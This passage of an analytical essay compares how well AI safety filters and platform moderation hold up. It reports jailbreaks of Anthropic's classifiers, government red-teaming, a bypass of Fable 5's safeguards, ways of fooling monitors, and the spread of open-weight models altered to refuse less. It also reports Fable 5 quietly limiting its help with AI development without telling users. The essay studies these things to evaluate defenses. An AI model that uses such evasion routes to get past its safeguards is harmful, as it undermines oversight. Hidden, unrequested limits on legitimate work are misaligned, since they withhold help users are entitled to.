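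Their model assumes attackers act independently, which stops being true when somebody publishes a technique. They also simulated the sudden release of a technique that defeated every safeguard. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because the harmful projects took time, so a developer who responded within a month would be fast enough. They acknowledge that this reasoning is hard to apply to harms that require only a few answers from the AI system.

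Redwood Research argues that repeated attempts can also help the defender. If a weapon project needs 100 answers and monitors have a 5% chance of catching each request, they have a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the project gets them all. That chance falls to 79% if the project needs 30 answers and to 40% if it needs 10. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each request is independent of the others, but a user who found a way to fool the monitors every time would never be caught. The proposal therefore uses several different monitors, which are harder to fool all at once.

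Even if each person had a 99.4% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of 200 would finish is about 70%. The proposal is to shut the service or strengthen its checks once more than three investigations are open. Cybercrime is closer to a platform's problem because the damage builds up over many requests. Redwood Research suggests that keeping harmful requests below 100,000 might be enough to hold damage under $100 million.

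### What the platform record predicts

Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through or how long finding one would take, so a prediction that somebody will eventually succeed is almost impossible to refute. Vassilev wants developers to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, and tests can measure that cost.

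| Prediction for AI filters | Basis in the platform record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter becomes easier to beat once its developer stops updating it | Spammers and other evaders learned to beat fixed filters | Skilled, paid attackers need as long after a year as they did at the start |
| Updates restore most of the lost recall without many more refusals of harmless requests | Retrained classifiers and Gmail's new text model | Old techniques keep working after updates, or refusals climb |
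| Filters stop most casual users, and a few persistent people account for most successes | Deletions on Facebook changed occasional offenders' behavior | First-time users succeed about as often as practiced ones |
| Checks on answers, the model's internal activity and whole accounts last longer than checks on requests alone | Facebook's use of signals that attackers couldn't easily change | Filters that read only requests last as long at the same refusal rate |
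| Techniques that get through tend to make answers worse | Heavier disguises lost readers | Techniques that work for months leave answers as good as unfiltered ones |
| Committed users go elsewhere when blocked, and casual ones mostly give up | Reddit's bans and Parler's shutdown | Both groups switch to other systems at similar rates |

The prediction about worse answers has the weakest basis, since a language model may understand a code much more easily than a crowd of strangers can. To test the predictions about durability, developers need attackers who report their successes, because a filter's logs don't identify the requests that got past it. Developers also need to keep the refusal rate constant during the test.

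## How AI filters have held up

Anthropic has run the kind of test needed to check these predictions, paying people to attack its filters and report what worked. It has published results for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025 and January 2026. Both aim to stop Claude, its AI model, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Training a filter from written rules

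Platforms mostly train their classifiers on real posts that people have labeled. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write the examples of forbidden content instead:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.
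2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests of every kind on the list, then both harmless and harmful answers to them.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and a language model invents further attacks based on known techniques.
4. Engineers train the classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of harmless conversations.

When a new danger or a new way of disguising one appears, the engineers can edit the rules, generate more examples and retrain the filter without waiting for real cases to accumulate. Facebook couldn't do this in 2019, when its classifiers missed the Christchurch broadcast because there were too few similar videos to train them on.

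The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. A filter like this can fail even when its classifier is right. During one test, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the estimate had passed the threshold, which gave a tester what looked like a complete success.

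Attackers later found weaknesses that came from checking requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read both together. Running it on every exchange would have taken 50% more compute than the old filters, so the final version has two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. About 500 in a million exchanges would end in a refusal.

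This design eases the trade-off between recall and false positives. The probe can have a low threshold because a false positive at that stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone.

### The old system against the new

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without training who wanted to build a weapon would need many answers and couldn't tell which were wrong, so an occasional success would be of little use. The table draws on both papers and on Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

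| | First generation | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks blocked | 95%, compared with 14% without the filters | No figure for the same attacks |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of exchanges flagged |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found in paid testing | One at first, four in later tests | None |

The 95% figure comes from a test of 5,681 ready-made attacks on filters for chemical weapons content. The filters' training examples did not include the disguises these attacks used, but nobody revised an attack after it failed, so the test did not measure adaptive evasion.

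People did revise their attacks in the challenge that Sharma and colleagues describe, but they were attacking an early prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic told them how the system worked and which of their answers had succeeded, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten of its questions. No submission got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give. This is a strong result, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice. The one universal jailbreak in the table came from a separate challenge.

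Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a first-generation system on live traffic, it refused 0.073%. From that rate, the drop to 0.05% is about 32%.

The evidence that the newer filters are harder to beat is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions and counted a technique as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

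| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Requests and answers checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with more than a 1 in 10 chance of finding one or none. The counts for the three newer systems are too small to rank them. A safer conclusion is that the successor is probably at least as hard to beat as the first generation, while costing far less to run and refusing fewer people.

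A universal jailbreak may still exist even though none was found in 1,736 hours of testing. The paid testers also found none in the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute tests systems from many developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that one model took 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse as another released six months earlier.

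*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, roughly the same increase of about 40-fold. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. If so, resistance differs between subjects because developers have worked more on some than on others. In that case, a filter's record on biological weapons doesn't show how well the same company blocks fraud or harassment, which are closer to what platforms moderate.

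The institute's experts succeed within hours while Anthropic's testers fail for thousands, but Anthropic's figure is the combined time of everyone who took part, including people who never came close. The average active participant in the 2025 challenge spent about 26 hours. Later testers needed 27 hours on average to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in a first-generation filter. Thousands of hours can therefore pass without a success because few people keep going for long enough.

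In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable model open to the general public. Anthropic reported that paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the model's cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for the next version, Fable 5.1, mentions no critical-severity jailbreak. The filters had evidently become hard to beat in cybersecurity as well as biology, though the institute's progress suggests that it might have succeeded with more time, as it had before.

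### Shared rewordings and a two-week repair

The paid tests reveal little about what happens when ordinary users work together. In January 2024, people used a Microsoft image generator to make sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. They shared rewordings that got past its filter, much as TikTok creators share algospeak. Microsoft then tightened the filter, but the images were already circulating on social media, so the change could only prevent new ones.

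These users didn't lose their audience by putting their requests in coded language, because the finished picture was clear without explanation. A filter that checked the picture as well as the request would have had a better chance of blocking it.

A later case followed the same cycle of discovery and repair, but researchers, rather than a crowd, found the weakness. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

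Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, just as platforms flag more harmless posts when they lower a threshold to catch disguised ones.

The 99% figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about, much like the good results Gröndahl and colleagues got from retraining. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and has started a program for outsiders to report them.

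The bypass may not have been very dangerous. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. It had set the filter to block some tasks that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the technique unlocked only tasks within that margin. A count of successful jailbreaks would not separate this kind of bypass from one that unlocked more dangerous tasks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could obtain it.

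### The cost to legitimate users

A wide safety margin means many false positives. Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. When a filter triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That is much higher than the weapons filter's 0.05%, even though the first figure counts sessions and the second counts exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and the filter triggered independently on each, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of exchanges. The Fable 5 filters covered far more subjects than the weapons filter, so the very low refusal rate in the 2026 paper applies only to a narrowly defined danger.

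The rate was higher still within the filtered subjects. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless exam questions, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the blocking of all 15 biology questions leaves little doubt that the filter was reacting to the subject more than to any danger. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the filter "sometimes comically" broad.

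This was mostly Anthropic's decision rather than a classifier error. The company wanted to release the model quickly, so it chose to reroute almost all biology questions until it had a more precise filter. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model itself rarely refused harmless requests. The problems for legitimate users therefore came mainly from the filters around it.

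Fable 5 also limited its help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the people involved. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After users objected to the secrecy, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible, Fortune (2026) reported. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined these filters.

Before that change, legitimate users had to guess, as creators on platforms do, whether a poor answer came from a hidden limit or an ordinary mistake by the model. This secrecy is harder to justify than secrecy aimed at phishers, because many customers develop AI as part of their ordinary work.

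In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter by rewriting the rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier. Rerouted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could then ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but could not get help with professional work in fields such as virology or toxicology.

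According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect the cybersecurity filters to interrupt them about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from a change in Anthropic's rules that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Anthropic's Opus 5 model.

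Like Google's figures for Gmail, these are relative improvements, reported without absolute rates. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report recall before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from making the classifier more lenient rather than more accurate.

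### One model in two forms

The same request can be dangerous from one person and useful from another. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly could not reliably determine who was asking.

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. For most uses, it sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other form, Mythos 5.2, is available to security teams and life scientists whose organizations Anthropic has vetted, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had already split Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from their Mythos counterparts in this way, and it said it changed Fable 5.1's safeguards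 in response to customer feedback.

A filter that is reasonable for the public can be pointless for vetted users, because it would stop far fewer attackers for about the same number of false positives. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask for a certain kind of attack code means harm, but that vetting reduces this to 1 in 100,000. Blocking 100,000 members of the public who ask for the code would stop 100 attackers and 99,900 other people. Blocking the same number of vetted users would stop one attacker and 99,999 other people.

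Benchmarks give some idea of how much the public filters reduce performance on other work. On a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. On a scientific research test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Because each pair is the same model, tasks that triggered the filters presumably account for most of the difference. The smaller gap in November doesn't show that the filters had improved, because the tests are different.

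Having two forms also puts a new group of people at a disadvantage. A student, an independent researcher or a small company may have a legitimate need but no institution to vouch for them. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could use it.

When access depends on approval, attackers shift from disguising their wording to disguising their identity, as they did when Facebook began to judge accounts by their connections. Approved accounts face fewer filters, so a single one that is stolen or held by a dishonest user could do more harm than a public account. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which helps most in catching misuse that takes many requests.

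### How the platform predictions have fared

The prediction that filters stop most casual users has the best support. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In the 2025 challenge, only nine of 113 submissions got more than six of the ten questions answered with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers. Most of the highest-scoring submissions exploited the scoring system and were less useful than their scores suggested. The people who succeed are mainly experts with time and good tools.

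The AI filters did much better than the LLM moderators in EvoHarmBench, which missed 80% of posts after twelve rounds of revision. The filters had several advantages. They were trained for a few narrow subjects and could check the answers too. They also accepted many false positives in those subjects, whereas the moderators were told to let doubtful posts through. The institute's 10-minute jailbreaks for other harmful content suggest that where developers have made less effort, AI systems do about as badly as platforms.

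The record is mixed on whether updates can restore recall without more refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic blocked a known technique within two weeks, but the fix caused more false positives. Anthropic did not reduce them until August in biology, and until Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity. Over a year or more, the weapons filter improved on both recall and false positives, as Gmail's spam filter did. So a developer may have to accept more false positives for a few weeks or months after an urgent repair, even if the filter improves in the long term.

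Checking answers as well as requests helps. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their challenge against different combinations of defenses. When the model's own training to refuse was the only defense, 14% of the prompts succeeded. A filter on requests cut this to 2%, and adding a filter on answers cut it to 0.5%. But the prediction was that such checks would last longer, and these figures only show that they were stronger when tested.

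It is also unclear how quickly a filter decays if nobody updates it. Testers found more weaknesses in the first generation over time, which fits the prediction. However, Anthropic changed the filter, the model and the questions between tests, so the results don't show whether attackers had improved. Researchers could measure the decay directly by keeping an old filter unchanged and paying equally skilled people to attack it every few months.

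## Where people go when an AI system refuses

People refused by one AI system have four main alternatives. They can switch to a competing service with looser rules, or run an open-weight model without the developer's filters. They can also use versions of open-weight models that other people have altered to refuse less and then shared. The fourth alternative is a single-purpose tool, such as a website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

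These alternatives clearly exist, but it is harder to show that people turn to them because of filters. Someone may choose an unfiltered model because a filter stopped them, because the model is free or private, or because a friend recommended it. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to compare people before and after a refusal with similar people who got an answer, much as the Parler study did with people who lost their main site. Most available figures on AI systems count models, downloads or visits, so they don't show why people chose a model.

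### Models that refuse less

People who download an open-weight model can remove most of its trained tendency to refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models altered in this way among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them under its content policy.

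The altered models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. Downloads were very unevenly distributed. The tenth most downloaded model had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Downloads are a better measure of demand than the number of models, but they don't measure how many people use them, because one enthusiast may try dozens of models and software can download a new copy each time someone sets it up on another machine. Download counts also don't record whether a person had first asked a filtered system and been refused.

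10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had made most of the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Deleting an original does little, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, which had supplied 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. How much users lost depends on how many of those models other accounts had also copied.

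Altered models spread faster after they became easier to make and install. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new ones a month. Then someone released a program that automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338. The number of new applications that use altered models also rose, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. That growth began to accelerate before the program came out, and 10a Labs links it to a service that made the models much easier to install. If stricter filters were the main cause, growth should have accelerated after companies tightened them, and the figures don't show that. Refusals may still be why many people wanted an altered model.

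Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs identified, 37% were general chatbots. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for things like fraud or writing malware, and considered the rest ambiguous. All the applications together had about 11,600 stars, which are bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. That is about seven per application, so most probably had few users.

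One company sells access to 144 models and lists altered ones alongside well-known ones from the big developers. One of the altered models costs $0.20 per million tokens of input, which is several long novels' worth of text. Criminologists found that offenders are more likely to switch when they know of an alternative close by, and a customer refused by one model here can pick another from the same list. The company's records could show how often customers change models right after a refusal, which would be much better evidence of displacement than any count of models.

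Some unaltered models also help with requests that other systems refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or carry out cyberattacks. Someone blocked by another company's cybersecurity filter could have asked Kimi K3 instead, and a count of altered models would not include it.

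However, the institutes found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at these tasks and could not complete the hardest levels of the test. A person who switched to it would have gotten an answer, but often a worse one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How much worse depends on the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now.

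*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models with a single index that allows comparisons over several years. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, as it does until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other major releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out.

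Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

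| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
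| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

A lag estimate of three or four months is therefore probably too low for judging filters. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant because it concerns a subject that filters restrict, and it is about twice Raschka's. The difference between public and secret tests also suggests a longer lag, because a developer can tune a model to public test questions, which wouldn't help someone with a new problem.

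All these figures also describe the best open-weight model, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. About 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion, few enough to run on a good laptop. These models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3 and probably much further behind. Someone who wants one of the largest models has to rent powerful computers or use a company that runs the model for its customers. Either way, a company can again keep records and close the account.

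Altering a model adds little delay. One Hugging Face account published altered versions of models from 72 families in 79 days.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models could be further behind the most capable systems. For displacement, it is more useful to compare open-weight models with what the blocked person could otherwise have used, normally a model sold to the public.

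### What a delay is worth

Even if everyone a filter blocks moves to an open-weight model, the filter can still reduce harm, because for a few months these people can't do things that only the newest closed models make possible. The benefit depends on what other people do during those months.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. When a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can use it to find and fix those flaws before attackers have an equally good model. This is why Anthropic's practice of giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters is useful. The table shows, for invented repair rates, what share of the flaws would remain when an equally capable open-weight model arrived.

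| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 25% | 42% | 18% | 8% |

A six-month delay removes most of the danger if defenders fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, but even nine months makes little difference if they fix only 2%. A delay of a few months would probably help less in biology, where the equivalent of a fix may be a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders.

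Security fixes can also help attackers. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users. An attacker who reads the code learns where the flaw is, which makes the task much easier than finding a new flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Filters on closed models no longer delay this kind of attack, because an open-weight model can already write the exploits. The developers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

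The same limit applies to any task that open-weight models can already do well. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but both can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Writing a convincing scam message takes far less time than that. If a closed model refuses to write one, the user loses perhaps a few minutes by switching to an open-weight model, and no future filter on closed models can change that.

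So the lag mainly reduces harm from people who need the most capable models. A filter reduces harm from everyone else only if they don't bother to switch models. If they do switch, the harm may be smaller because the new model is weaker, or larger because nobody can notice misuse of a model running on someone's own computer.

### Taking the skill out of the model

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals won't help anyone do it. Moonshot applied this idea before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during that training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the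 ordinary programming tasks.

It then used an in-house test to compare versions trained with and without the material. The test gives the model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint. The model has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for two other models on the same test.

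| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier concludes that the effect was measurable but limited, and suggests that the skill comes largely from training on code in general. Finding a flaw to exploit it requires much the same understanding as finding it to fix it, so a developer could probably remove much more of the skill only by making the model a worse programmer.

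Displacement reduces the benefit further, because an attacker who wants the best open-weight model can switch to DeepSeek's. The highest score available to that attacker therefore falls from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the drop in Kimi's own score. Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight model to extend what AI can do in cybersecurity, which is a more modest aim than preventing attacks. It also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. The change did keep Moonshot from setting a new record for open-weight models on this test, but the benefit will be gone if DeepSeek or another developer releases a stronger one.

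Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The test can't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because it measures what the model can do, not what people do with it. Someone could also train the released model on the missing material, although that would take a lot of computing power for a model this size.

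Governments could go further and forbid the release of very capable open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the United States debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have come too late for models already published, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Banning the tool

The European Union has instead banned a particular use. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, companies may not sell such systems in the EU and nobody may use them there. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban.

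If a website's only purpose is to undress people in photographs, authorities can enforce the ban against the site itself. They don't need to filter requests or decide what any particular request meant, so disguising one doesn't get around the ban.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions under which the ban covers general image generators. The prohibited images must be a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without significantly modifying the system, and the system must lack adequate safeguards. A company can therefore comply by having an adequate filter, and regulators will have to judge what counts as adequate. The wording also seems to exclude the developer of an open-weight model that produces such images only after substantial alteration. Someone who altered the model and offered it for that purpose would still be breaking the law. The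 Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which reports an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. Only a site governed by Estonian law appeared to be gone. Most operators had therefore not closed voluntarily, but it was too early to tell whether enforcement would work because there had been no time for any.

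The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. Visits are better evidence of use than a count of models, though one person can make many visits. They are not evidence that refusals drove people to these sites, because many visitors may never have tried a general image generator. People using Microsoft's image generator to make sexual images of Taylor Swift could reword a refused request instead of going to another site.

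The October figures will be a useful baseline. If visits from the EU fall over the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably responsible. Researchers would also have to count visits to new sites and allow for people in the EU who use VPNs to appear to be in another country. Even then, web traffic would not include anyone who had switched to running an altered image model at home.

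The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. So a site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, and an operator outside Europe might ignore the fine.

How people find these tools therefore matters. On the day the ban began, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. The Commission said app stores are often the main way people get the apps. Removing the apps from stores would make little difference to someone who already has a site's address, but it could stop a teenager who has only heard that such apps exist and goes looking for one. Instagram's search blocks were likewise most likely to affect newcomers.
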